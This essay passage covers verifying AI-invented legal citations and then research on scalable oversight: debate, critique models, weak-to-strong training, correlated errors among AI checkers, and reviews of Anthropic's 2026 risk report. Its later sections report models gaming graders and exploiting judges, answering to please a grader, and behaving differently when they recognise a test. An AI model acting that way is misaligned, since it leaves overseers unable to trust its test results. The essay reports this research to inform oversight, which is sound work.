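A check inside the firm is separate from the drafting tool and can cover work from any source, including an associate who used AI without saying so. LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes a product that gives the signing partner a record that someone has checked every citation. Its maker presents the report as proof that the partner met their ethical duties. That seems optimistic, because signers cannot delegate their duty and *Noland* requires the responsible lawyer to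 personally read each cited case. The record would still help a partner decide what to read first. The firm pays for the software, and its clients and the partner benefit.

A citation check at the court's filing desk would cover every filing, including those from people without lawyers, who account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that courts screen filings automatically at or before submission. Walter (2026) proposes in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* that filers submit the cited cases with each filing, so that software can compare the two. Another article in the National Law Review proposes that every citation link to an authoritative source, since nobody can link to a case that doesn't exist. But a filer could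 link an invented name to a different real case, so the court would need to compare the names as well.

False flags would be the main difficulty. Suppose a court system receives 100,000 briefs a year with 20 citations each, and its database lacks 10% of real cases. The screen would then flag about 200,000 citations to real cases. If the court rejected those briefs, it would punish people for gaps in its own database. It would be better to ask the filer for copies of the cases it couldn't find. That is about two cases per brief, and a filer who has read them should already have copies. Clerks would then need to check only the citations for which no copy arrived.

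Opponents and judges now do much of the checking. In *Noland*, the California court refused to award the other side any of the sanction money, partly because that side's lawyers had not pointed out the false citations. Verma suggests that lawyers may therefore need to check their opponents' citations too. A filing-desk screen would spare both sides some of that work, at the court's expense.

### People without lawyers

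Courts increasingly expect everyone to check AI output, whatever tools they have. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that filers in that state, with or without a lawyer, must independently verify AI-generated citations or risk losing their case. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that in November 2026 the Tenth Circuit federal appeals court began requiring human review of all filings that use AI.

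A large firm can meet these rules with its existing subscriptions. Without a subscription, a single search of a commercial database can cost up to $100. A tenant fighting an eviction alone can use CourtListener's free lookup page, but it checks only one citation at a time, and Liu and colleagues found that it misses about a tenth of real ones. Official advice doesn't always help either. New Jersey's December 2024 guide for people representing themselves did not mention AI or invented citations.

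Canada has made it much easier to check whether a case exists. CanLII, a free database funded by the legal profession, has nearly all court decisions since 2001, and an Ontario tribunal reasonably said that the check takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But when Liu and colleagues wrote their proposal, CanLII did not allow automated access by AI agents, so a free checker couldn't use it.

Liu and colleagues want American courts to provide free access to all their decisions, with official page numbers. Taxpayers would pay for this, and commercial publishers would lose some of their advantage. People without lawyers would gain the most, because they could check that the cases they cite are real, as courts already require. They would still need help judging whether a real case supports their argument and whether a better one exists.

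## Supervising AI on work that people cannot judge

A tenant who has confirmed that a legal case exists may still not know whether it helps them. More supervisors will be in this position as AI systems take on work that the people responsible for it could not have done themselves. For example, a manager might have to approve security code that nobody on the team fully understands. *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the idea to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

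Testing such a method requires a researcher who knows the right answers and a supervisor who doesn't. One solution is to choose tasks that experts can judge but the supervisor can't. Non-experts supervise an AI system, with AI help, and experts then grade the result. Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran experiments like this in 2022, based on researcher Ajeya Cotra's idea of sandwiching, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Similarly, a law firm could have paralegals review AI-written tax memos and tax partners grade the reviews. If the paralegals accepted 12 of 40 flawed memos, they would have caught 70% of them.

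This design works only while some expert can grade the work. When no expert can, a laboratory has to assume that a method that succeeded on easier work will also succeed on harder work. The same assumption is already unsafe when applied to AI systems' skill.

### Critics

A *critique model* reads another model's work and points out possible flaws, and a person or a weaker model judges which of them are real. The method relies on the critic noticing errors the judge would miss, and on the judge recognizing an error once the critic points it out. In earlier studies that Elasky and colleagues describe, critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics also invented some. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticize, which offsets some of the benefit.

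Elasky and colleagues tested critics with AI judges. A strong model answered programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its answers, and a weaker model judged whether the answers were right. In some runs, a critic built on the same strong model also gave its opinion. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic cut by 7 to 10 percentage points the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed, and barely increased the share of right answers that it rejected. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

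The critic failed to help where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Judges in those pairings also checked much less after a critic gave its opinion, and treated that opinion as testimony to summarize. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but lawyers make a similar mistake when they take the presence of a citation as a sign of accuracy. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit, so a single critique provided most of the benefit without the extra exchanges.

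### Debate

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that if an answer is false, the opponent will find a flaw in it and the judge will recognize the flaw. The judge may make mistakes, as long as the mistakes don't consistently favor the false side. If most judges share a false belief, the debater whose answer fits that belief has an advantage.

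In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps people correct false beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of the human judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement, did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

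The improvement is probably real, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is low, since guessing would be right half the time. The published percentages fit a sample of 92 judges, and with so few, the result is not clearly better than guessing. Debate seems to have recovered much of the accuracy that judges had lost to false beliefs, without making them good judges of the subject. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% under weighted voting.

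AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. This inconsistency is a problem for developers who want to replace human judges with cheaper AI ones.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most people who use AI at work are in the position of the judges with a single adviser, an arrangement researchers call *consultancy*. In earlier experiments with human judges, many mistakes under consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. However, those advisers had to defend a wrong answer half the time, and a chatbot drafting a memo is not told to do this. Elasky and colleagues therefore let their models choose which answer to defend, which makes the comparison fairer.

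Debate has helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge had not seen, and less when the judge could read it too. Part of its value may therefore be that it directs the judge to the right passage, as AI highlighting does in a legal complaint. Cooperation may suit some judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges.

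Developers also want to use debate in training, with the judge's verdicts as rewards. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026. In one, debate training reduced *reward hacking*, which is behavior that scores well without doing the task as intended. In the other, it raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

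A supervisor can also provide the examples a model learns from. In *weak-to-strong* training, a weaker model labels the examples and a stronger model trains on the labels. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Collin Burns and colleagues found that the student can end up more accurate than its teacher. The student can surpass its teacher only if it already has much of the relevant knowledge and the teacher's errors are too irregular to learn, because it may well pick up a mistake that the teacher makes every time.

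In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks. The students started at 75.1% accuracy and their teachers at 79.2%. After training, the students reached 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for students trained on correct labels. On questions where the teacher was wrong but correct labels would have led the student to the right answer, the students were still right 71.9% of the time, so they did not simply copy their teachers' mistakes.

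Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the teacher's. This relationship remained but was much weaker after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy.

These teachers were weak only in that they were smaller. Training on the task had already made them more accurate than the students were at the start. It is harder to supervise an AI system that is better at the task from the beginning, and this experiment provides little evidence about how well someone would do that.

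### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Critics and teachers are more useful when their mistakes differ from those of the model they help supervise. Likewise, two checkers who review the same work are more useful when their mistakes differ from each other's. If each misses 20% of the errors and their misses are independent, 4% of the errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2).

*Correlated errors* are errors that two workers or checkers make on the same items more often than chance predicts. If both checkers miss a share *m* of errors, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

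share that both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the share of errors that escape is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. A supervisor who assumed independence would expect 4%.

Adding more checkers helps very little if they all share a blind spot. With more than two, how much they help depends on how their misses overlap. In the table, all the checkers are assumed to succeed or fail together on half of the errors and independently on the other half, which gives every pair a correlation of 0.5.

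| Number of checkers, each missing 20% | Errors that escape if misses are independent | Errors that escape if misses are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

When checkers tend to miss the same errors, going from two checkers to five more than doubles the checking but removes only two more errors in every hundred. Adding a single checker that tends to miss different errors would remove more.

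### How similar AI models' mistakes are

Error consistency, the measure of overlap that Geirhos and colleagues developed for images, treats any two wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues adapted it to language models as CAPA, which keeps the formula but calculates observed and expected agreement differently. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

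The measure calculates the observed agreement on each question by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adding the products. It then averages this agreement over all questions. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *a* and *b*, and each question has *k* options, the expected agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / (*k* − 1). The second term assumes that each model's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options.

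For example, suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence. Each gets 80 right, and both get 12 of the same questions wrong. Error consistency is 0.5, the same as the correlation between the two checkers above. CAPA also depends on which wrong answers they chose. It is 0.54 if their wrong answers match on all 12 questions, but 0.31 if they match on only four, the average if each model picked among the wrong answers at random.

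Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. In a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Among 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were also more alike, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

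Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more alike, but accurate models made similar mistakes whoever built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A law firm that buys its drafting tool and its checker from different vendors may therefore still have a checker that shares many of the drafting tool's mistakes.

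When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A judge weaker than the model it grades has this second problem by definition, unless the stronger model can show the judge why its answer is right.

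Some of the measured overlap comes from flaws in the tests. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same answer and been marked wrong. In six, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and they can't explain agreement across thousands of others. But a strong model makes few real mistakes, so faulty questions make up a larger share of its apparent mistakes, which could exaggerate how similar the best models are. Both Goel and Kim used the test that Bradley examined. Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when models rated job applicants, where faulty answer keys were not the problem, although people can reasonably disagree about those ratings.

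All three studies predate the models of 2026. They support the general warning that different AI models are not independent checkers, but they don't give an error correlation that a supervisor could use for two current models.

### A person and an AI, or two AIs

A person may be a better second checker than another AI system even if the person misses more. Suppose the first AI checker misses 20% of errors. A second AI checker that also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5, lets 12% escape. A person whose misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the AI system's could miss half of all errors and still do just as well. (If the two miss shares *m* and *n*, the last part of the formula becomes *ρ* times the square root of *m*(1 − *m*) × *n*(1 − *n*).)

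Those correlations are invented, but some evidence supports the assumption that the errors of people and AI systems overlap less. In the puzzle study by LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, AI configurations tended to share more failures with each other than with people.

A person who sees the AI system's answer first can lose this advantage. In the eye-tracking study of British breast-screening readers, the median reader working alone missed 29% of the cancers that the AI system had missed. With the AI prompts, the median reader missed 61% of them. If the AI system missed 20% of all cancers, both checkers would miss about 6% of all cancers when the reader works alone and about 12% when the reader sees the prompts. The correlation between two checkers' errors therefore depends on how the checkers work together as well as on which checkers are used.

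These calculations also assume that someone corrects every error that either checker finds. If the person can overrule the AI system and wrongly dismisses a quarter of its correct warnings, another 20 of every 100 errors go uncorrected. This may partly explain why doctors with GPT-4 did worse in the diagnosis trial than GPT-4 alone. Requiring people to check the source before dismissing a warning would preserve most of the benefit, but they would spend more time on false alarms.

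Where people are too expensive, using a mix of AI models as judges may help a little. Carro and colleagues set up panels of AI judges that discussed a debate before deciding. On panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true on diverse panels. But none of the ways of combining AI judges significantly improved the group's accuracy.

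### What carries over from law

The legal experience supports several habits that apply in any field. Supervisors should measure error rates task by task, because a system that never invents a statute may still overlook the one that decides the case. They should spend their limited time where each minute of checking prevents the most harm, which may not be in the hardest passages. The checker should tend to miss different errors from the author, unlike in *Mata*, where a lawyer asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citation. A certification of review, such as Morgan's signature in *Wadsworth*, is poor evidence that the review was good.

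The analogy is weakest where the supervisor has no independent way to check the work. A lawyer who doubts a citation can look it up in a legal database, and a mathematician can run a formal proof through Lean. A supervisor has no similar way to check whether a new training method will make the next model less honest. Trying the method would provide some evidence, but the supervisor may first have to decide whether to try it.

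Without a way to look up answers, the supervisor also can't measure how well the checking works. A law firm can plant fake citations in drafts and count how many its reviewers catch, because the firm knows what a fake citation looks like. The supervisor of a stronger AI system can plant only the errors that people know how to make. A high detection rate on those errors offers some reassurance, but errors that nobody has thought of could be much harder to catch.

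One response is to break the judgment into parts that a person can check. In the protocol of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person accepts an AI system's claim only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most 20% on every check, regardless of the results of the others, three checks would let through at most 0.8% of false claims. The person would not need to understand the whole answer. But someone has to establish that the 20% limit is correct and that a false claim that passes one check is no more likely to pass the next. Both are hard to show for claims that nobody can judge directly.

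### When the delegate learns what the grader likes

Looking up fabricated citations exposed them immediately, and they were not tailored to fool the reviewer. Training against a grader can produce errors that are harder to catch. Each mistake the grader detects lowers the model's reward, so training tends to remove those mistakes and leave the ones the grader misses.

Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and the grader catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50% overall. If training removes the errors that the grader caught, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones remain. With the same skill, the grader would now catch only 18% of such errors, even if the model did not intend this.

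A model may also learn to work out what the grader rewards and act on it, which is called *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of text suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To measure reward-seeking, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training them on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy learned that graders reward coding style A while the developer's leadership prefers style B. The second copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy used style A than the second copy did. If the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that cared more about the developer's wishes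 would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader. Their preferences between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, changed much less. The training also affected honesty in a test where the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version's choice depended heavily on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, while the early version's choice depended on this much less.

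The method seems to measure what it should, since a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit its grader had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. But the main result comes from unfinished versions of one model, so it shows that this kind of training can increase reward-seeking, but not how common reward-seeking is in the models people use.

Reward-seeking makes a good record much less informative. Suppose an honest model passes an honesty test 95% of the time and a dishonest one passes 30% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the model is honest by about three. But if the dishonest model recognizes what the test rewards and also passes 95% of the time, no number of passes is evidence of honesty.

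Junior lawyers also learn what a partner likes, and some write for approval. They differ from a model partly in degree, because an associate gets feedback on perhaps a few hundred drafts and a model on vastly more. An associate also has duties to the client and the court that don't depend on the partner's opinion. Still, partners who reward confident drafts and complain about stated doubts have probably always received fewer warnings than they needed.

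### Whether a developer's safety evidence is enough

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a detailed attempt to judge AI systems that nobody can fully check. One section covers *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It had previously rated the risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

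The rating is based partly on the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". The claim has four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, the training processes Anthropic used, and its tests of the models' alignment. From any one of these alone, Anthropic concludes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion therefore depends on the four not all being wrong for the same reason. If each favored safety by three to one and they were independent, together they would favor it by 81 to one. If all four relied on the same behavioral tests, the total could be little better than three to one. They probably overlap partly, since similar tests are part of why earlier models are thought to have been safe.

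*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined this part of the case in October for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

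A partner can similarly be confident that a memo did no harm because nobody relied on it, without knowing whether it was right. That confidence is reasonable only until someone relies on a memo. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, each more capable model needs a new assessment, and the absence of catastrophes from earlier models would be little evidence that the new one is safe.

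The disagreement about detection predates this review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with the company mainly over how sensitive its alignment tests were. The tests had missed some misbehavior, and models may act differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic lists this awareness among the limitations of its August case. The August report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude's review may raise useful objections, but Goel's results are a reason not to count it as an independent check.

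Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process.

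METR had much more access for two November assessments of the risks from AI systems that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even with this access, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

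Those redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, a legitimate one, was that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment on the main points.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of outside groups "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. Cotra also argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on private judgment. Developers could meet part of this objection without revealing how they build their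 models by publishing how many planted examples of each kind of misbehavior their monitors caught, and letting outsiders choose some of the examples.
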